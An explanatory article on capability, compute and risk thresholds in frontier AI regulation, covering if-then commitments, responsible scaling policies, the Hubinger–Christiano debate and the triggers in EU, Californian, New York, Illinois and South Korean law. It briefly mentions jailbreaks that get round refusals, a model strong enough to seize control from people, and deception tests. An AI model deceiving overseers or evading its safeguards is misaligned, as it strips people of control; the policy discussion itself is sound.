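# Capability thresholds and risk-based criteria in the regulation of frontier AI

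## What are capability, risk and compute thresholds?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must add specified safeguards or stop work. The usual example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. AI companies began writing such thresholds into their own policies in 2023, and lawmakers have since had to decide whether to build on them.

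The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legal terms for these models vary. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats these terms as overlapping but not synonymous attempts to identify the most advanced systems. Statutes mostly identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is a disputed proxy.

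### The if-then commitment

A capability threshold is usually the condition in what Holden Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

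Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon. In Karnofsky's worked example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions as they came up or diagnosing a failed step from a photograph. Many more people could then attempt such a weapon with some hope of success. He puts the tripwire at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

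Once a model reaches that point, the developer needs two safeguards. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Neither safeguard is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the refusal training, so even perfect refusals would give little protection after a theft. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before any model reaches the tripwire.

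The early pause reflects the difficulty of testing. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which amateurs with a model and basic equipment try to release a real pathogen. Developers instead run capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task at its full ability. Most of these use easier tasks than the one of concern, such as answering questions about biology. A model may also perform better with different prompts, more tools or further training, so testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. To allow for the remaining error, a developer can leave a safety buffer by setting the test result that triggers safeguards below the level thought dangerous.

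Companies that have adopted a threshold for weapons advice define it in different ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects their wordings. At the time of the update, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy such weapons. OpenAI compared the help that a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. Meta looked at how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Because OpenAI's baseline was fixed at 2021, a model could cross its threshold even if a rival's product already gave the same help, but on a natural reading of Meta's wording, that model would not cross Meta's.

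### Four things a trigger can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. For instance, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Proposals for frontier AI mainly use training compute, company size, model capability, and risk. These measures differ in how closely they track harm and how early anyone can know them.

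Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations that a computer performs to train a model. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The best-known thresholds are 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A developer would need about 530,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the computers can check it without seeing the model. Using more compute costs more, so most small firms stay below the thresholds. Compute also tracks ability to some extent, because models have tended to improve predictably as developers trained them with more of it. *Governing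 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could follow scarce chips and energy to see who was scaling up and roughly what the next model would be able to do.

That link has since loosened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks the longer it could think. Training totals do not include the compute a model uses while answering. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though its training compute almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations. The total has also become harder to define, because it is unclear whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data or a failed run that the developer restarts. Heim and Koessler had advised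 regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later stages used so little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that those stages had grown from about 1 percent of the training budget to between 10 and 20 percent, which weakens that reason.

One proposed fix is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given ability, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations that uses it counts as 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. They defend raw compute only as an initial filter for deciding whose models deserve a closer look, and would use other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. Limiting compute to this role answers the complaint that it is crude, but does not fully resolve the case of o1-mini, because the filter must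 still pick out the right models.

A trigger can also be based on the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its models, such as how it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the list of models, and start-ups avoid the burden of regulation. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have doctrines against that.

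Dangerous models from small developers are a harder problem. If the ability to advise on weapons spreads to models well behind the frontier, a spending trigger would not cover them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point with DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models have been very influential. They add that a common measure such as headcount could exclude Anthropic and OpenAI while including large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending excludes those firms, but it still misses a dangerous model that costs little to develop.

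A capability threshold would cover a model that can advise on building weapons, regardless of who built the model or how little it cost. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute, because the danger comes from abilities that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find medicines may help others find toxins. However, abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base pre-training duties on abilities nobody has yet seen, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Principles to Rules*. A capability threshold also doesn't account for how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access, or how well a health system would cope with an outbreak.

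Some capability definitions are relative. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no fixed figure. The standard therefore rises as models improve, but this suits the weapons example poorly, because advice that would let an amateur start an epidemic is no safer once every leading model can give it.

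Risk thresholds take in the missing factors. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a society will tolerate. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

expected harm = probability of the event × harm if it happens

If releasing a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm would be ten deaths a year, and the threshold would determine whether that is too many. Regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, so that rare disasters and frequent small accidents have separate limits. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member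 of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Risk thresholds can use the same unit for every danger, so a regulator can treat cyberattacks and epidemics alike. But they depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably for AI, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

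### Triggers and duties, rules and standards

A legal requirement has a trigger, which determines which developers it covers, and a duty, which is what those developers must do. All four quantities concern only the trigger. The trigger and the duty are easy to confuse because an if-then commitment states both in one sentence, but they can vary independently. For example, two laws with the same $1 billion trigger could impose different duties, one to publish a document and the other to obtain a licence.

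Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes what it requires in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as reasonable care, leaves the matter to the later judgement of a regulator or court. Schuett and colleagues, who write of "principles" where others write of standards, describe the trade. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would serve the goal. The choice is a matter of degree, and it can differ from one requirement to the next within a single law. Triggers and duties can each take either form:

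| | Rule (fixed in advance) | Standard (judged later) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** (what brings a developer under the requirement) | The developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or its model has passed a set score on a named test | The developer's model could give an amateur a substantial chance of making a weapon of mass destruction |
| **Duty** (what the developer must do) | Run a prescribed test before release and keep the weights under listed security controls | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm |

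SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used training compute as the trigger that determined which models it covered, and gave their developers a duty to take reasonable care. The objection that the bill covered the wrong models concerned the trigger, while the objection that nobody could know what "reasonable" required concerned the duty.

The table also shows that a capability threshold need not be a rule. Karnofsky's tripwire depends on a "substantial chance", and his safeguards on whether an attacker would "reliably fail". Both require judgement, though on a much narrower question than reasonable care does. The threshold becomes a rule only when somebody specifies the test and the passing score. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while assessment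 methods are still new.

### From company policies to law

The idea took its present shape in September 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The proposal describes a policy that states which abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models. ARC Evals expected voluntary promises to fall short, and clarified a month later that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy also in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine numbered versions of it, up to 3.4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Policies of this type are generally called safety frameworks.

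At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. All but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia contained capability thresholds. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had published no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

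A company can rewrite its own commitments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its own commitments in the previous two years. It adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

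Advocates of writing capability thresholds into law make two claims for them. The first is that governments will adopt a clear, risk-based criterion more readily than a vague standard. The second is that legislators can set the threshold so low that the models a stopped lab already has would be too weak to do great harm. A stopped lab is a developer that may not scale, release or use a model until it meets a stated condition.

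## Why would a government adopt a legible risk-based criterion sooner than a vague standard?

The claim that governments will adopt a clear, risk-based criterion more readily than a vague standard goes back to *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay that Evan Hubinger posted in October 2023. Hubinger disclosed in its first lines that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft its Responsible Scaling Policy. At that point, only Anthropic had adopted the type of policy he was recommending to governments.

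Hubinger compared capability thresholds with the campaign for a pause in AI development, not with vague laws. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger welcomed the public support that campaigners were building, but he thought they had no coherent policy to offer. Much of his argument no longer holds when it is extended from pauses to vague legal standards.

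### Hubinger's argument

In Hubinger's plan, labs first commit to stop scaling when a model reaches a stated level on capability tests, and to resume only when they meet targets for safety and security. Governments then use the labs' system as the basis for binding law. At first, the plan relies almost entirely on capability evaluations, which can show that a model is too weak to seize control from people. They cannot clear a model that is strong enough to do so, and nobody yet knows which test could show that such a model would never try. Hubinger wanted labs to state this gap explicitly in their policies. He hoped that researchers would later fill it with tests of whether developers understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A lab that failed those tests would have to move resources from scaling into that research. He described this as one way things could go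 well, and said he did not expect it to happen by default.

One reason governments might go along is that officials can act on a concrete request. A legislator can require every lab to have an RSP with certain contents, but one asked for "a pause" must work out who stops, what they stop doing, and until when. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into the RSPs. Anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now, though he thought the best way to get one was an RSP with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

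Hubinger also called the policies "clearly and legibly risk-based". They restrict a model only once it has an ability that could lead to harm, so an outsider can see what the restriction is for. If a company asks why the government is holding back this model and not last year's, the official can answer that this one could help someone make a pathogen. Hubinger did not think the exact choice of test mattered much for the risk of human extinction, because he expected most dangerous abilities to rise together. Advocates could therefore concentrate on the abilities that policymakers find most salient. Researchers could check whether the abilities do rise together, and change course if not.

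A capability threshold is "risk-based" only in the loose sense that somebody chose the capability with a harm in mind. Hubinger's argument needs no estimate of how likely that harm is, and a legislator can understand the threshold without trusting anyone's probabilities. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, a critique from the same debate, points instead to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. The best plants now operating achieve about one in a million years. The critique argues that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare disasters that they understood badly, and that an industry learns to estimate such risks by practising.

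Another premise is that the strictest conditions are easier to accept because they bind only future, more powerful models. Hubinger thought that labs and governments would give up potential future value much more willingly than value they already had. A lab that promised in 2023 to halt at some distant level of capability gave up no product it was then selling. But when a model approaches that level, the developer has something to lose and a reason to ask for different terms. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in 2026, and in *Responsible scaling policy v3* the person who led the work welcomed the removal of old requirements, saying they had distorted the company's safety efforts.

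Thresholds should also provoke less opposition from people who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous. If they are right, no model reaches the threshold and the law never restricts anyone, though somebody must still test every covered model to confirm that it is harmless. Hubinger made a similar offer to supporters of open release, who want developers to be free to publish model weights. Developers could keep publishing weights below some level of ability. He would set that level lower for open models because the risk of misuse is greater, so their developers would reach it sooner than competitors.

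Hubinger's last political premise is that voluntary commitments make legislation easier. If 80 percent of companies have committed to a safety standard and the rest have not, a government can take the obvious step of requiring the rest to follow it. He also drew on research into how American presidents get their programmes through Congress, which suggests that legislative success adds to a president's political capital rather than using it up. An early RSP with openly acknowledged gaps could therefore count as a win that advocates build on. The 80 percent argument works best if the companies have all committed to roughly the same thing, and METR's collection of their wordings shows that they often have not.

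### Objections and replies

The six-month pause was a concrete proposal that named a duration and a reference model. Hubinger dismissed it on the ground that nobody actually liked it, and some readers replied that they did. One of them quoted the letter's request for a pause of "at least" six months, and Hubinger asked how much longer it would last and what would end it. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, described the letter as saying that the pause should end only when developers had affirmatively demonstrated that scaling was safe. He wanted them to demonstrate this to outside bodies, because a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe feels the same competitive pressure that drives scaling. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, thought the letter was simply asking labs to stop building bigger AIs, and that everyone could work out the terms of a restart afterwards.

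Hubinger's proposal is no more concrete than the other camp's about the terms of a restart. For the most dangerous models, his RSP explicitly leaves the condition for resuming unspecified. It is more concrete about when to stop because it lets developers continue until then. The two camps therefore disagreed about how much risk to accept in the meantime as well as about clarity.

Other critics worried that if governments demanded tests before the science was ready, researchers would supply tests of whatever they could already measure, and might do less work on the harder question of whether a model is safe. A lab could also pass tests for every known danger and still miss an unforeseen one. Hubinger replied that capability tests already existed, that he was not asking for safety tests before researchers could build them, and that every plan for a good outcome assumes a solution to some unsolved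 problem. Paul Christiano, who did much to develop the idea of RSPs, accepted that unknown dangers were a valid concern but doubted that they would be enough to move governments, since nobody can shift the burden of proof by fiat. His prediction about governments is plausible, but it does not reduce the chance that tests will miss a danger.

A related objection challenges the premise that dangerous abilities rise together. A lab that has to pass a test will work on suppressing the ability being tested, which may then stop rising with the others. A legislature that chose the ability most salient to its members could end up measuring the one that labs had trained away. Hubinger's plan to check the correlation would help only if somebody kept checking after the law took effect.

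David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, disputed Hubinger's statement that developers can already run capability evaluations reliably. He argued that new ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear often and without warning, and that a model combined with tools may do far more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his wording had probably been too strong. He suggested adding a threshold to the RSP for a model's ability to correct its own errors, since that ability is what would make such techniques and tools powerful. Past that threshold, developers could deploy the model only where they could test the whole system in advance. The amendment is sensible, but another threshold makes the policy harder for a legislator to follow.

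An inadequate policy may also satisfy officials. People keep pressing for a better policy when the current one is plainly too weak, but the pressure may stop if it looks adequate to a government that cannot judge it. Hubinger shared this worry and gave it as a reason for advocates to work on the content of RSPs. The disagreement came from two views of politics. One is that legislators will attend to AI only briefly, so a weak law uses up the opportunity. Hubinger believed instead that small measures lead to larger ones until they add up to something sufficient. His evidence came from presidents and Congress, which is not closely related to technical regulation. Christiano argued more modestly that outsiders can criticise a specific published policy but can do little with a vague promise. His argument is stronger because it does not depend on how legislators behave after a first success.

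The last objection is that a threshold permits everything below it. Adam Scholl quoted an interview from that month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Amodei meant this as praise, but people who thought developers should already have stopped saw it as the plan's flaw. Hubinger thought the next generation of models was very unlikely to pose a substantial risk of extinction. One critic shared this intuition but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in training compute. With a world population of about eight billion, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

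Part of this dispute was about the name. Aguirre preferred "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling", and another reader proposed dropping "scaling" because the word assumes that scaling will continue. Christiano agreed that "responsible scaling" might be the wrong label, and thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not being responsible. The substantive objection depends on where the threshold for stopping is set. If it could be set so low that a lab that stopped there posed little danger, as Hubinger also believed, then permission to scale up to it would concede little.

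### Christiano's case for a conditional pause

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, posted eleven days after Hubinger's essay, Christiano wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He believed a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk far more than RSPs could. But the world had not united around that goal, and he thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone, with chip production continuing, might even backfire, because hardware would accumulate, developers would catch up faster when they resumed, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules.

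An RSP offers a conditional pause instead of an immediate moratorium. Governments that impose a moratorium now must accept all its drawbacks based on a forecast. Under a conditional pause, they agree in advance on the findings that would require a halt, and accept the drawbacks only if those findings are made. By then developers would have measured the hazardous abilities and would know how hard they were to control, and Christiano expected such evidence to make a halt much more feasible. He estimated that very good RSPs, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold while needing significantly less political will than a global moratorium, though he called the comparison of political will debatable.

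Christiano's tenfold figure also relied on strong assumptions. When readers questioned it, he explained that he had in mind international regulation, export controls on countries that stayed out, and standards that would flag more than 90 percent of unsafe cases. Even if this required less political will than a global moratorium, it could still require far more than any government has. One critic thought the estimate was wild, arguing that the outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to make AI systems safe, and that a pause of a few years might not change that. Christiano answered that the difference between low and high effort could be about a thousandfold in a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years. The critic then revised their estimate slightly, to a reduction of about 1.25 times.

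The argument depends on the evidence that creates political will arriving before the catastrophe, and early enough for governments to use it. Christiano's estimate reflected the chance of getting such evidence in time. The need for timely evidence also helps to explain why he would have accepted a threshold that he thought too high. He favoured a lower threshold than Anthropic's, or stricter protection for any system bigger than LLaMA, a model that Meta had released earlier that year. But he said that he was not the median voter, and that after making his case he would look for a workable compromise.

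Like Hubinger, Christiano did not think voluntary policies were enough, and he wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make regulation easier by informing lawmakers about existing practice and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions can be necessary. He would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He said he was not a policy expert, but that the experts he had spoken to broadly agreed with him.

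In a retrospective comment on Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025, a reader thought it wrong to call voluntary RSPs "pauses done right", because companies were unlikely to pause unilaterally until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reader thought RSPs that governments made binding, ideally through international regulation, might deserve the description. Hubinger replied that government action had been a step in his plan from the start. This is true, but his title did not distinguish voluntary RSPs from binding ones.

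The same comment questioned two of the premises. The reader saw no likely path to 80 percent of companies having reasonable RSPs in the time that might be left, and noted that Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the next level of capability more than a year after its first policy. The reader also doubted that durable American regulation was possible in the political climate, even if the companies did their part. The EU's AI Act came closest, but the reader doubted that the EU had enough leverage over technology companies to make it last. METR later counted twelve published policies, which shows that the voluntary stage went further than in 2023, but the count doesn't show how many of the policies met the reader's criterion of being reasonable.

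### From a pause to a legal standard

Hubinger's premises give much weaker support for choosing a legible criterion over a vague legal standard. A duty of reasonable care may be vague, but it isn't a nebulous request, because legislators know how to enact it and courts have long experience in applying it. A duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm also specifies the harm to be prevented. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with such a duty in 2024, which shows that a vague standard can at least win a legislative vote, although the governor vetoed the bill.

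The premises about timing and sceptics partly hold here. A duty of reasonable care applies from the first day, whereas a capability threshold imposes its main burden later. A company that builds harmless models would need to take little care, but it could not be sure how little until a court or regulator told it. A clear threshold avoids this immediate uncertainty, so a company might prefer it. Voluntary adoption of thresholds could support either kind of law. A government could write the companies' thresholds into a statute, or impose a general duty and let courts consider common industry practice when deciding what is reasonable.

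Economists have studied the choice more directly. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow compares the costs of the two forms. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody must work out in advance what it should require. A standard usually costs more to use, since each person subject to it must interpret it before acting and each adjudicator must interpret it again afterwards. The cost of creating a rule arises once and the saving recurs with every use, so a rule pays when enough cases come up:

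number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed capability rule costs $20 million more to prepare than a vague standard and saves $500,000 in legal and technical work each time someone applies it. The rule would recover its extra cost after 40 cases. Twelve companies that each released three covered models a year would produce 36 cases, so the rule would have to last a little over a year. If its tests went out of date in six months, the standard would be cheaper. Frontier AI has few developers, which limits the number of cases, and the science changes quickly, which shortens the life of any rule. Both favour a standard.

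Kaplow's other consideration favours rules. People are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, but a standard's exact requirements are decided only after they have acted. For an ordinary accident, the prospect of a later judgment may be enough to make a company careful. It would work badly for an engineered epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage and no judgment could undo it. This is a good reason to settle what the law requires before a model is released, but a regulator could do so without a detailed rule. It could apply a general standard in advance, for example by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

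Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple, like a speed limit, or very complicated. A capability threshold with a hundred pages of test protocol would be fixed in advance, but few legislators could say what it meant. A criterion can therefore be a rule without having the legibility that Hubinger valued.

His theory concerns which form costs society less, not which form governments will choose. The legislature bears the cost of writing a rule before it votes, while most of the cost of a vague standard falls on companies, regulators and courts after the vote. Legislators who are short of time and expertise therefore have a reason to enact the standard and leave others to work out what it requires. Companies that dislike the uncertainty may lobby against the standard, but frontier developers are unusually able to cope with uncertainty.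 Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations partly on this assumption, since only a handful of rich companies build these models.

### Does frontier AI suit rules yet?

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argue that lawmakers should write a specific rule only when they understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They add that a greater need for legal certainty favours specific rules. A conflict between the companies' interests and the public's often does too, although closely overseeing how companies apply a general principle may work instead.

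Schuett and colleagues then apply these tests to a legal duty to maintain an RSP-style policy, and conclude that the duty should stay rather abstract for now, because attempts to set capability thresholds had only begun, there were no best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which abilities. An abstract law would describe the policy's purpose and main components and require developers to have one, while a specific law might set the thresholds and prescribe when to run which tests. They thought that no legislature, regulator or standards body was well placed to write the specific version, because companies held most of the expertise, as well as private information about the models. Legislation could still be at least as detailed as the commitments companies had made in Seoul.

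Schuett and colleagues leave open whether developers' conflicting interests favour rules or principles. Developers have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety, so a government may not want to let them decide what a principle requires. But for the same reasons, they will look for ways round a rule. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. They recommend close oversight in either case, perhaps with regulators working permanently in the developers' offices.

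Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, because assessing a safety measure is easier than specifying one. This partly answers the fear that officials will accept an inadequate policy, but only if they have the expertise to assess it. Schuett and colleagues admit that regulators had little of that expertise in 2024 and urge governments to build it quickly. Without it, companies would decide for themselves what a general duty meant.

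Schuett and colleagues expect the law to become more rule-based as best practices emerge. A mature version might resemble the American guidelines for biological laboratories, which sort biological agents into Biosafety Levels and prescribe containment measures for each, down to the position of handwashing sinks. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system. American nuclear regulation, however, moved the other way, from concrete rules towards principles. Schuett and colleagues would accept a more rule-heavy approach to AI sooner if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could develop them equally well, and if legal certainty were a main aim of policy. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held, though they thought lawmakers could already write specific rules for some matters, such as the information that developers must report.

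This advice weighs against putting test scores into a statute, but it allows for a threshold described in words, such as Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice. Such a threshold is legible in Hubinger's sense because a legislator can see the harm it is meant to prevent, though a regulator or court would still have to judge whether each model crosses it.

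## What triggers do the laws in force use?

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have enacted laws aimed at frontier models, and each law identifies those models mainly by the number of operations used to train them. None of the laws requires a developer to stop when a model reaches a specified ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. They address abilities less directly, chiefly by requiring companies they already cover to write down the capability thresholds they use.

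The European, Californian and South Korean laws are in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
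| **California SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a basic report at each release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | California's two triggers | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
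| **Illinois SB 315** | California's two triggers | Much as in New York; large developers also hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| **South Korea AI Basic Act** | 10²⁶ operations or more, plus cutting-edge technology, plus a likely wide and significant effect on fundamental rights | Assess and mitigate risks over the model's life, set up a risk management system, submit the results to the minister | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |

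### The European Union's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Formally, the main trigger is having high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Testing every model against that definition would be slow and open to dispute, so the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has this original figure. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the annotated *Article 51* on a separate site that tracks the Act.

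A provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market, can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will. It may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require those arguments to rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). For instance, a provider might show that a training run went badly and that the finished model does no better on standard tests than models trained with a tenth of the compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

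Article 52(4) also lets the Commission designate a model that the presumption does not cover, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A small model with unusual abilities, such as o1-mini in 2024, could therefore come under the European rules. The American state laws give no agency a comparable power.

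The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the fixed figure of 10²⁵ operations corresponds to them less closely as models improve. A provider that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028 will probably be far behind the leaders. It could argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones and therefore carries no systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It could argue this even about a model that helps amateurs to make weapons, as long as the leading models helped them more. The Commission might well reject the argument, but the wording of the definition would give it little support for doing so.

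### Three American states and South Korea

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, available in the AGORA legislation database as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before training is finished.

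The total includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. California's legislature did not follow Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. SB 53 does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, although the recitals of the EU's AI Act do count it. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside SB 53, because the definition of a developer depends on the compute the developer itself has used.

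Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, must report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments in the release report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

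New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same two triggers. The version the governor first signed defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models (JD Supra, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The compute for the smaller model had to cost more than $5 million. An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended text also omits the distillation clause.

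Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which repeats most of California's wording and adds an annual audit requirement. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because frontier developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

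New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but a developer meets it by filing details of its owners, addresses and contacts and paying its share of the state's costs, regardless of what the model can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

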